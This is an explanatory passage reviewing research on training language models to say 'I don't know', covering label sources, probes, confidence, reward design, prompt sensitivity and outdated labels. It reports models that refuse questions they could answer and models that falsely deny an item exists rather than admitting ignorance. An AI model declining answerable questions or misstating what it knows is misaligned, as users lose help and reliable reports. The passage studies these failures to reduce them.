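Schulman's proposed remedy was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training favours those that earn a higher reward. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs c points. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering is worthwhile when

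p > c / (1 + c)

With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of 3 points, the threshold is 75%. The writer's knowledge no longer matters, because the reward depends on the model's own chance of being right.

### The standard recipe

Developers can also keep training on written examples but let the model's own results determine what each example says. The usual procedure has six steps:

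1. Collect factual questions with reference answers.
2. Have the target model answer each question, once or several times.
3. Grade the answers against the reference.
4. Mark a question as known if enough of the answers are right, and as unknown otherwise.
5. Pair each known question with a correct answer, and each unknown question with "I don't know".
6. Fine-tune the target on these pairs.

Three papers from 2023 and 2024 established this approach. R-Tuning, by Hanning Zhang and colleagues, divides the questions according to whether the model answered them correctly. *Alignment for Honesty*, by Yang and colleagues, samples several answers per question and also tries having the model state its confidence along with its answer. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, by Cheng and colleagues, also trains the model on pairs of replies with one marked as better, so that it learns to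 prefer admitting ignorance to giving a wrong answer.

For Llama 3, Meta used a version of the recipe that it calls knowledge probing. It took passages from the model's training data and had Llama 3 write questions about them. Llama 3 then answered each question several times without the passage and graded its answers against the passage. When the answers were informative but consistently wrong, Llama 3 wrote a refusal to use as a training example. Developers can make a nearly unlimited supply of questions this way without paying people to write reference answers.

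The grader in this recipe is often a language model. It only checks whether the target's answer agrees with the reference, so it isn't predicting what the target knows.

### Borderline questions

If a model gets a question right half the time, grading a single answer labels the question more or less at random. A lucky guess or an answer in an unexpected format can also produce the wrong label. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) argues that these labels teach the model an inconsistent boundary between what it should and shouldn't answer.

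One solution is to sample ten answers to each question and keep only the questions where all ten are right or all ten are wrong. This strict filter would discard about two thirds of the questions that a model gets right 90% of the time, because the chance of ten right answers in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%.

An and colleagues instead train a probe on the target's hidden states, using the target's graded answers to 10,000 trivia questions. They apply the probe to the remaining questions and keep the 25% furthest from its decision boundary. Each training example contains either the correct answer or "I don't know", depending on which side of the boundary the question falls.

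They score the results with a measure of reliability that combines two others. Helpfulness is high when the model still correctly answers the questions it could answer before training, and truthfulness is high when it declines the ones it used to get wrong. For example, suppose a model could answer 60 of 100 questions. After training, it answers 45 of those correctly, gets 3 wrong and declines 12. Of the 40 it used to get wrong, it declines 30 and still gets 10 wrong. Then

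helpfulness = 2 × 45 / (2 × 45 + 2 × 3 + 12 + 10) ≈ 0.76

truthfulness = 2 × 30 / (2 × 30 + 12 + 10) ≈ 0.73

Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, here about 0.75. A model can therefore get this score even after losing a quarter of its correct answers. The table shows reliability, multiplied by 100, on new trivia questions.

| How the researchers taught the model to abstain | Llama3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
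|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt, no training | 48.8 | 63.2 |
| Graded answers (R-Tuning) | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Probe's labels, no filtering | 75.7 | 73.3 |
| Probe's labels, clearest 25% of questions | 77.1 | 77.6 |

Using the probe's labels instead of graded ones made little difference, helping one model slightly and hurting the other. Leaving out the unclear questions added 1.4 points for Llama and 4.3 for Qwen. So the improvement seems to come more from choosing clear examples than from any advantage of hidden states over grading. The method requires less grading but still some, because the probe learns from graded answers.

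### Labels without reference answers

Asaria and colleagues wanted to avoid grading answers. They measured the model's confidence in each answer by the average log-probability it gave to the answer's tokens (words or pieces of words). If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the average corresponds to a probability of √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.6, per token. They ranked the training questions by this measure, wrote "I'm not sure" as the answer to those with the lowest confidence, and kept the model's own answer for the rest.

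They compared this with a version of R-Tuning on 700 test questions, setting the threshold so that both methods answered about the same share of questions. Before training, 44.5% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers were wrong. Of the answers it still gave after training, 14.9% were wrong when training used graded labels and 16.4% when training used the model's confidence. They found no statistically detectable difference between the methods on any of the six models. That doesn't prove the methods are equally good, and they trained each model only once with each method.

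A developer also can't work out where to put the threshold from confidence alone. Asaria and colleagues chose theirs to match the results of the graded version, so a developer without graded answers would need another way to decide how often the model should abstain.

The main weakness of the method is that when a model is confident in a wrong answer, that answer goes into the training data and the model is trained to repeat it. Asaria and colleagues report that 36% of all questions ended up with confidently wrong answers. This figure must come from a setting in which the models abstained much less, because in the comparison with R-Tuning they answered at most about 7% of the test questions wrongly. These errors can be found by comparing the model's answers with reference answers, but not by measuring its confidence.

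An and Xu (2025) use reinforcement learning in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*. Their method, FiSCoRe, has the model answer each question ten times and say each time whether it is "sure" or "unsure". A separate model groups the answers that mean the same thing. The model being trained earns a reward for saying "sure" with an answer if its group contains at least five of the ten answers, and for saying "unsure" if the group is smaller. An "unsure" response counts as an abstention.

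By itself, this reward would encourage a model to give the same wrong answer every time and say it was sure. An and Xu therefore also reward answers that match the reference, so FiSCoRe still needs reference answers. Its advantage is that it keeps measuring the model's behaviour throughout training. In the standard recipe, the labels describe the model before fine-tuning and can become outdated as training changes what it knows.

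### Measuring the target or asking for a judgment

With graded samples, developers observe whether the target answers correctly. This is neither introspection nor outside judgment, because nobody asks the target what it knows or tries to estimate it.

FiSCoRe also measures behaviour, by counting how often answers agree. Token probabilities come from inside the target, and probes read its internal signals, but neither method requires the target to report anything. Asking for a judgment would mean asking the target whether it knows the answer to a question, or asking another model or a person whether the target knows it.

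Measurement is accurate and inexpensive, so a judgment would have to compete with it on both. If a target gets a question right 90% of the time, the chance that five or fewer of ten sampled answers are right is about 1 in 600. Labels are less reliable for questions the target gets right about half the time, but mistakes there matter less because the target barely knows or barely doesn't know the answer. By contrast, when Xiao and colleagues trained two large models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer correctly, the predictions were no more accurate than always saying "yes".

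Sampling answers to short factual questions also takes little compute. Ten 20-token answers to each of 10,000 questions total two million tokens, which is very little compared with model training. Another model's judgment might be useful where there is no reference answer, or where each attempt takes hours, as with a large programming task. It could also help developers choose which questions to test.

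### Lost answers

Models trained to abstain often decline questions they could have answered. An and Xu took their training questions from Pararel, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions about facts. The table shows the percentage of all questions, including those it declined, that Llama3-8B answered correctly.

| Test questions | Before training | R-Tuning | FiSCoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pararel | 48.8 | 40.5 | 59.4 |
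| TriviaQA (trivia) | 68.4 | 26.3 | 61.7 |
| Natural Questions (search queries) | 37.1 | 10.8 | 21.7 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 65.3 | 14.6 | 52.4 |

After R-Tuning, the model lost about a sixth of its correct answers on the kind of question used in training, more than 60% on trivia, and more than three quarters on science questions. It seems to have learned a general tendency to decline questions, well beyond those it was trained to decline.

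The choice of training questions probably explains part of this. When An and colleagues applied R-Tuning to the same model using trivia questions, the model scored 69.9 out of 100 for helpfulness on the science exam, compared with 32.1 in An and Xu's study. The two studies graded answers differently, so the comparison is only approximate.

The training method matters too. After An and Xu fine-tuned Llama3-8B on labels from another measure of uncertainty, it answered only 24.0% of the trivia questions correctly. It answered 47.3% correctly after reinforcement learning with the same training data, and 61.7% when FiSCoRe's reward for each answer was added. However, FiSCoRe scored lower than R-Tuning on overall reliability for Pararel (74.3 against 79.0) because it was worse at getting the model to decline questions it couldn't answer.

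After training on their own confidence, the six smaller models in Asaria and colleagues' study also became very cautious, answering only 8–38% of questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of all questions answered wrongly fell from 44.5% to about 6%, but the share answered correctly fell from 55.5% to about 32%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, the model's score on 100 questions rises from 11 to about 26. If a wrong answer loses only half a point, the score falls from about 33 to 29.

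Declining too often is also a problem for honesty. Researchers count a model as knowing an answer if it is right in a majority of attempts. By that definition, a model that says "I don't know" is making a false statement if it would usually answer correctly when made to answer. Accuracy figures alone can't show whether this has happened, because fine-tuning may also have made the model forget some facts. To find out, researchers would have to make the trained model answer the questions it declined.

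### When other training makes models less willing to abstain

Training for other goals can make a model less likely to abstain. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions with no definite answer, such as what dose to give a dog whose weight the user hasn't stated. Two models trained to reason abstained 24% less often on average than the versions without that training. Another model, whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training, also abstained less after the stage that rewarded correct answers to checkable problems.

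The earlier formula suggests a reason. If a right answer earns a point and everything else earns nothing, the penalty for a wrong answer is zero, so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than declining.

The models in that study are now old, but newer ones have a related problem. In *DECLINECRAFT*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) asked 27 models questions about features added to Minecraft after March 2025, such as how much protection copper horse armor gives. If a model's training data ends before a feature appeared, developers can label questions about that feature as unknown without testing the model. Larger models answered ordinary questions about the game more accurately, but neither size nor release date was significantly associated with how often models admitted they lacked the information.

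Without documents to consult, 8 of the 13 models that could work with or without reasoning made significantly fewer of these admissions when they reasoned first. Many of the lost admissions became denials that the thing in the question existed. Qwen3-32B, for example, replied that copper horse armor wasn't a recognised item and so gave no protection. Counting such denials as abstentions changes the findings about reasoning and release date. But a model that makes such a denial is claiming knowledge it doesn't have, so training data needs to teach models to say they don't recognise something without concluding that it doesn't exist.

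## Can another model's judgments replace a model's own in that data?

A developer could build abstention data by testing another model, the labeller, instead of the target. The developer would write an answer for every question the labeller got right and "I don't know" for the rest. How many of these labels are correct for the target depends on how much the two models' knowledge overlaps.

Suppose the target knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions. Suppose also that the two models are both right or both wrong on 80 of them, which is about what Ashuach and colleagues found for pairs of models on factual questions. The labels on the other 20 questions are then wrong for the target. Let T be the number of questions the target knows, L the number the labeller knows, and D the number on which they differ. Then

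false "I don't know" labels = (D + T − L) / 2

answers that teach guessing = (D + L − T) / 2

| Questions the labeller knows | False "I don't know" labels | Answers that teach guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 of 60 | 0 of 40 |
| 60 | 10 of 40 | 10 of 60 |
| 80 | 0 of 20 | 20 of 80 |

The total is 20 in every row. A more knowledgeable labeller changes only the kind of error, unless it also agrees with the target more often.

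The example uses the labeller's own success as the label, so it is pure projection. The labels could be better if the developer asked the labeller about the target and the labeller had learned that the target was weak in history. They would probably be worse if the labeller only read the questions and rated their difficulty, because models are poor at ranking single questions by difficulty. The example also treats knowledge as all or nothing, and the result depends heavily on the overlap between the two models. If they agreed on 70 questions instead of 80, 30 labels would be wrong.

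A model trained on wrong labels doesn't necessarily reproduce all of them. With a labeller that knows 60 questions, "I don't know" appears on 75% of the questions the target doesn't know and 17% of those it does. A target with a reliable internal signal of what it knows could still learn from this data to say "I don't know" when it doesn't know the answer. With a labeller that knows 80, the questions the target doesn't know are split evenly between "I don't know" and an answer, so the target has no clear pattern to learn for those questions. A very strong labeller may therefore do more harm than its error count suggests.

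The wrong labels also follow a pattern, because a labeller mostly fails on hard questions. A target model can therefore fit these labels quite well by learning which questions are hard, without using any signal about its own knowledge.

### Training on another model's labels

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested this with Llama-2-7B in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* They built three sets of abstention data from the same trivia questions, one each from the results of Llama itself, Mistral-7B and Baichuan2-7B. A question counted as known only if all ten of a model's sampled answers were right. They then fine-tuned Llama on each set. The table shows how it handled the test questions afterwards.

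| Source of the labels | Answered correctly | Declined, didn't know | Declined, knew | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 29% | 46% | 19% | 6% |
| Mistral-7B | 18% | 51% | 28% | 3% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 9% | 53% | 36% | 2% |

Cheng and colleagues add the first two columns of results to get a truthfulness score. Llama scored 75% when trained on its own labels, 69% on Mistral's and 62% on Baichuan's. A model that declined every question would have scored 55%. Telling Llama in the prompt to admit when it didn't know, without any training, gave 67%, which was better than training it on Baichuan's labels.

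Much of the difference arises because Mistral and Baichuan failed more of the training questions than Llama did, so they produced more "I don't know" labels. Llama declined 78% of the test questions after training on Mistral's labels and 89% after training on Baichuan's, compared with 65% after training on its own. A developer could correct for the imbalance by removing some of the extra labels.

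Llama may also have become worse at choosing which questions to answer. After training on its own labels, it answered 35% of the questions and got 83% of those right. After training on Baichuan's labels, it answered only 11% and got 84% of those right. If it had kept only its most reliable answers, its accuracy should have risen by more than one percentage point.

A later experiment failed in the opposite direction. In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) train models to check themselves before replying. In each training example, the model answers a question, answers a related question that probes the same fact, and then answers the original question again. It gives the answer if its two answers to the original question are consistent and abstains otherwise. The researchers keep only examples in which a right first answer leads to a reply and a wrong one leads to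 abstention.

After training on examples made from its own answers, Gemma-2-9B declined about 16% of trivia questions, and its share of wrong answers fell from 22% to about 10%. After training on examples made from Qwen2.5-7B's answers, it declined 1.5%, barely more than the 0.9% before training. Qwen declined about 29% after training on its own examples and 0.3% after training on Gemma's.

The number of examples with each label can't explain why Gemma declined so rarely. Qwen knows fewer of the answers, so its examples should have made Gemma too cautious. Altinisik and colleagues suggest that each family of models represents uncertainty in its own way, so examples from another family don't match the internal signals of the model being trained. That is possible, but the examples also contain Qwen's right and wrong answers, so Gemma may have learned to spot inconsistencies in Qwen's mistakes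 that don't occur in its own.

When both models come from the same family, the results match the arithmetic more closely. Qwen2.5-3B declined 15% of questions after training on examples from the larger Qwen2.5-7B, about half as many as it declined after training on its own examples. Gemma-2-2B declined 4% instead of 25–28% after training on examples from Gemma-2-9B. Smaller models were better sources for larger ones than the reverse. Gemma-2-9B was right on 86% of the questions it answered after training on Gemma-2-2B's examples, and on 88% after training on its own.

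### A comparison with equal numbers of labels

To test whether a model's own labels contain anything that other labels don't, an experiment must keep the number of "I don't know" labels constant and change only which questions get them. Moon (2026) did this with OLMo 3 7B and Qwen2.5-7B in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*.

Moon's prompts include a threshold t. A right answer scores 1 point, declining scores t, and a wrong answer scores 0, so answering has a higher expected score than declining only if the model's chance of being right is above t. Moon fine-tuned each model on trivia questions (2,276 for OLMo), which appeared under four different instructions. With no rule, or with an instruction never to abstain, the training example always contained an answer. With a threshold of 50% or 90%, it contained an answer if the model's confidence was above the threshold and "I don't know"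 otherwise.

The confidence was the model's P(True) for its own answer, after Moon used graded answers to convert it into a realistic chance of being right. OLMo's confidence was above 50% on 56% of the questions and above 90% on only 3%.

The control used the other model's confidence to choose which questions to answer. At each threshold, Moon ranked the questions by that confidence and selected the top ones to be answered, matching the number answered in the original data. The answers still came from the target. The control therefore changed neither the number of "I don't know" labels nor the facts in the training data, the two complications in the earlier experiments.

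Moon then compared how well the trained models chose which questions to answer when they answered the same number. OLMo did no better with its own labels than with the other model's (a difference of −0.001). Qwen did better with its own by 0.020 (one-sided 95% lower bound 0.011). The average advantage across the two models is about 0.009, which is consistent with the very small self-advantage in predicting correct answers, although the scales differ.

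OLMo's choices also beat a simple policy that used only the dataset, the type of fact and the subject's popularity, but not a policy that used other models' accuracy on each question. Moon had decided in advance to call the result self-knowledge only if both models did better with their own labels. OLMo didn't, so Moon calls what it learned a difficulty prior, meaning a general estimate of which questions are hard.

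The difference between the two models may not mean much. The Qwen result comes from one training run and 500 test questions. OLMo rarely answered at high thresholds, so any improvement in its choices of which questions to answer would be hard to detect. At a threshold of 75%, which was not in its training data, it answered about 1% of the questions. It declined 94–95% of the questions it had previously answered correctly with a corrected confidence above 75%.

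The comparison also can't show whether another model's labels could replace the standard recipe's, because Moon's labels came from confidence and not directly from graded answers. Another model's confidence may be nearly as good a guide as the target's own, but graded answers could be better than both.

### How fragile the trained behaviour was

The source of the labels mattered much less than the wording of the prompt. The table shows the share of questions OLMo answered at the 75% threshold, or under an equivalent rule, after training on its own labels. The figures after training are averages over three runs.

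| Prompt | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The wording used in training | 38% | 1% |
| The same, plus "Keep your reply to a few words" | 97% | 94% |
| A penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer | 42% | 36% |
| An instruction to answer only if more than 75% sure | 93% | 37% |

Asking for a short reply almost completely undid the training. The request gave the model no new information about its chance of being right, so if its abstentions had reflected what it knew, it should have kept abstaining. Moon also trained a version on four thresholds instead of two. That version responded more sensibly to the threshold, answering 64% of questions at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%, but it still answered 93% when the prompt asked for a few words.

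Wording can also make a model abstain too much. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that adding an "Unknown" option to the same questions raised abstention by 34.5 percentage points on average. The paper argues that training data often mixes up cases where the model can't answer with cases where it can but chooses "Unknown" because that seems safer. Labels from another model would add a third kind of case, where the target model can answer but the labelling model couldn't.

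A developer therefore can't tell from a test with a single prompt whether either kind of label has worked. Moon's trained model would look extremely cautious with one prompt and reckless with another.

### Is it honest to decline because a question is hard?

A model with only a difficulty prior says "I don't know" because models usually fail questions of that kind. Such statements can be well calibrated across many questions and still be false when the model does know the answer.

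Suppose a model knows the answers to 15 of 50 hard questions and gets those 15 right every time. One of the 15 asks when a small railway bridge opened. If the model can't tell the 15 from the other 35, its best estimate of its chance of answering any given question correctly is 30%, and that estimate is perfectly calibrated. If it therefore answers "I don't know" to all 50, 35 of those statements are true and 15 are false, including the one about the bridge.

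One can defend the model by saying that honesty depends on what a speaker believes, not on whether every statement is true. If someone says "I don't know" straight away to a question about medieval tax law and later remembers reading the answer, we wouldn't call them a liar. A model may be in the same position. On questions that only one of two models could answer, even Ashuach and colleagues' probes barely beat guessing. If the model has no better evidence than the question's difficulty, relying on that seems reasonable.

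The objection is that "I don't know" is a statement about the speaker. A model with only a difficulty prior would give the same reply about the bridge whether or not it had learned the year, so the user couldn't tell from the reply whether this particular model knew it. If two models learned when to abstain from the same labels, both would decline the question about the bridge, even if one of them knew the answer.

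Developers could test this by teaching a model a few obscure facts, using no examples of abstention, and confirming that it answers correctly when told it must answer. They could then ask the same questions normally. The model should start answering them if its abstentions depend on what it knows, and keep declining if they depend only on difficulty. For comparison, developers would also need to ask about similar facts they hadn't taught the model, because any fine-tuning might make it more willing to answer.

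The defence seems right that the model isn't being deceptive, but the objection to its wording also seems right, because the model has no good evidence for the claim "I don't know". A model in this position could truthfully say "I often get questions like this wrong" instead. That is true of the bridge question as well, and the user could still ask for a best guess, which in this case would be correct.

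The opposite error is probably more serious. A model with only a difficulty prior will answer an easy question as confidently as any other easy question, even if it never learned the fact. Its confidence may be calibrated across all easy questions, but the user can't tell which answers are guesses, and adding a general warning to every answer wouldn't change that.

### Using an outsider to decide what to test

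The developer could use an outside model's judgments as a starting estimate rather than as final labels, and correct that estimate with a few of the target's graded answers.

Suppose the target answers correctly nine times in ten when it knows the answer, and one time in ten, by luck, when it doesn't. If the developer ignores the labeller and grades just one answer per question, 10 labels will be wrong on average. That is half as many as with the labeller that knows 60 questions and agrees with the target on 80.

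Combining the two sources doesn't directly improve these labels. If the target fails a question that the labeller got right, there is only a 36% chance that the target knows the answer. If the target succeeds where the labeller failed, the chance is 75%. The developer should therefore use the target's graded answer in both cases.

But the labeller can show which labels to check. Its result conflicts with the target's graded answer on 26 questions, which include 8 of the 10 wrong labels. The developer could collect two more answers to each of the 26 questions and use the majority result from the three answers.

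| Method | Answers from the target | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller only | 0 | 20 |
| One graded answer per question | 100 | 10 |
| One graded answer, plus two more if it conflicts with the labeller | 152 | 3.7 |
| Two graded answers, plus a third if they conflict | 218 | 2.8 |

With the labeller, the developer needs about 30% fewer answers from the target than with the last method, but gets about one more wrong label. The saving matters little for short factual questions, though it could be worthwhile if each attempt took hours. The developer would also have to test the labeller, but could reuse the results for many targets.

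A language model's estimate of a target's overall accuracy can't show which labels to check, and it may not help much even for its original purpose. When Shan and colleagues tested their predictor on eight benchmarks they hadn't used in development, starting from Claude's estimate made no measurable difference to the final score.

Correcting a predictor's probabilities may take only a few hundred graded answers. Moon tested a rule, applied outside the model, that let OLMo answer only if its corrected P(True) was above the threshold. On a scale where declining every question scores zero, the rule scored −0.89 at the 75% threshold without correction. With a correction learned from 100 graded answers, it scored −0.04; with 200, +0.02; and with 2,540, +0.04. These figures are for a model's own confidence, but a similar correction also removed most of the calibration error of Xiao and colleagues'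 general predictor on new questions.

However, the graded answers have to come from similar questions. Moon also learned corrections for 12 model versions from trivia questions and applied them to a dataset that ranges from popular to obscure subjects. At the 75% threshold, the rule then did worse on average than declining every question.

### Using an outsider to check the answers

An outsider can also check the target's answers for mistakes, which makes the questions that only the outsider can answer an advantage. The labeller that can answer 80 questions would teach the target to guess on 20 of them, but as a checker it could catch the target's wrong answers to those 20. A labeller that can answer 60 could catch 10, and one that can answer 40 could catch none. A checker would have to be stronger than the target in the areas where the target makes mistakes, and it should reject an answer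 only if it is fairly confident in a better one.

Such a checker could catch some of the confident mistakes that enter the training data when labels come from the target's own confidence. It is mainly useful when reference answers are unavailable.

In an early version of this idea, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024, *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*) used other models to decide, after a target model had answered, whether it should abstain. In their cooperative method, other models review the answer, and a judge reads the reviews and decides whether to accept the answer. In their competitive method, other models write passages supporting different answers. The target reads each passage and answers again, and it abstains if its answer changes in most cases.

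These methods beat all 11 alternatives in 9 of 12 combinations of model and task, and their decisions about whether to abstain were up to 19.3% more accurate than those of the strongest alternative. The benefit of using other models depended on which model they reviewed. On a broad multiple-choice exam, reviews by other models led to the right decision about abstaining 71% of the time for Mistral-7B, compared with 56% when Mistral reviewed its own answers from several angles. For the stronger ChatGPT, self-review did better, at 73% compared with 66% for reviews by other models. Measuring how often ChatGPT's sampled answers agreed did slightly better still, at 74%.

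The competitive method shows the danger of too much checking. ChatGPT was right on 95% of the exam questions it still answered, but only 60% of the decisions about whether to abstain were correct. It had evidently given up many right answers after reading arguments for wrong ones.

Predictors that learn from graded answers have made checking more effective. Xiao and colleagues used their general predictor to decide which of Llama3-70B's answers to accept while keeping the error rate at 5%. Coverage was 30% higher than with Llama's own probabilities, and 10.8% higher than with a predictor trained on a single model's answers.

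These checks require at least one extra model call every time a user asks a question. A developer could instead run them once on the training questions and replace the answers that fail with "I don't know". The target would then have to learn from those examples which of its answers are likely to fail, and it would face the difficulties that Moon's experiment revealed.

### Why labels go out of date

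Even labels based on the target's own graded answers can become outdated as fine-tuning changes what it can answer.

*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) measured this effect with Llama-3-8B on a multiple-choice exam. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the questions it already answered most accurately and confidently. The model then improved on 69% of the questions it had previously got right less than half the time. The paper concludes that outdated labels are a major reason models learn to decline too often, because training still teaches the model to say "I don't know" to questions it has become able to answer.

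The 69% counts improvements, which don't always make a label false. A question that went from 10% to 20% correct counts as an improvement, but the model still doesn't know the answer by the majority rule. On a multiple-choice exam, some of the improvement could also come from the model getting better at the format.

Training may affect knowledge less when most of the examples teach abstention. Moon tested OLMo before and after training with an instruction never to abstain, and its accuracy rose by 1.5 points. This suggests it hadn't generally lost the answers it was now declining to give. But it may have lost some answers while gaining others, so some individual labels may still have become wrong.

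Using another model's labels doesn't avoid the problem, because the target changes during training regardless of which model supplied the labels. In the 100-question example, the labeller's labels are wrong on 20 questions from the start, so the target's own labels would have to become wrong on 20 to be as inaccurate. If training enabled the target to answer a quarter of the 40 questions it didn't know, 10 of its own labels would be out of date.

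Developers can limit the damage by retesting the target during training and replacing the labels that have changed. If they can't retest every question, other models' results could help them choose. A question that the target used to fail but most other models answer correctly is probably worth retesting, since the fact is likely to be common in training data and the target may have been close to answering correctly.
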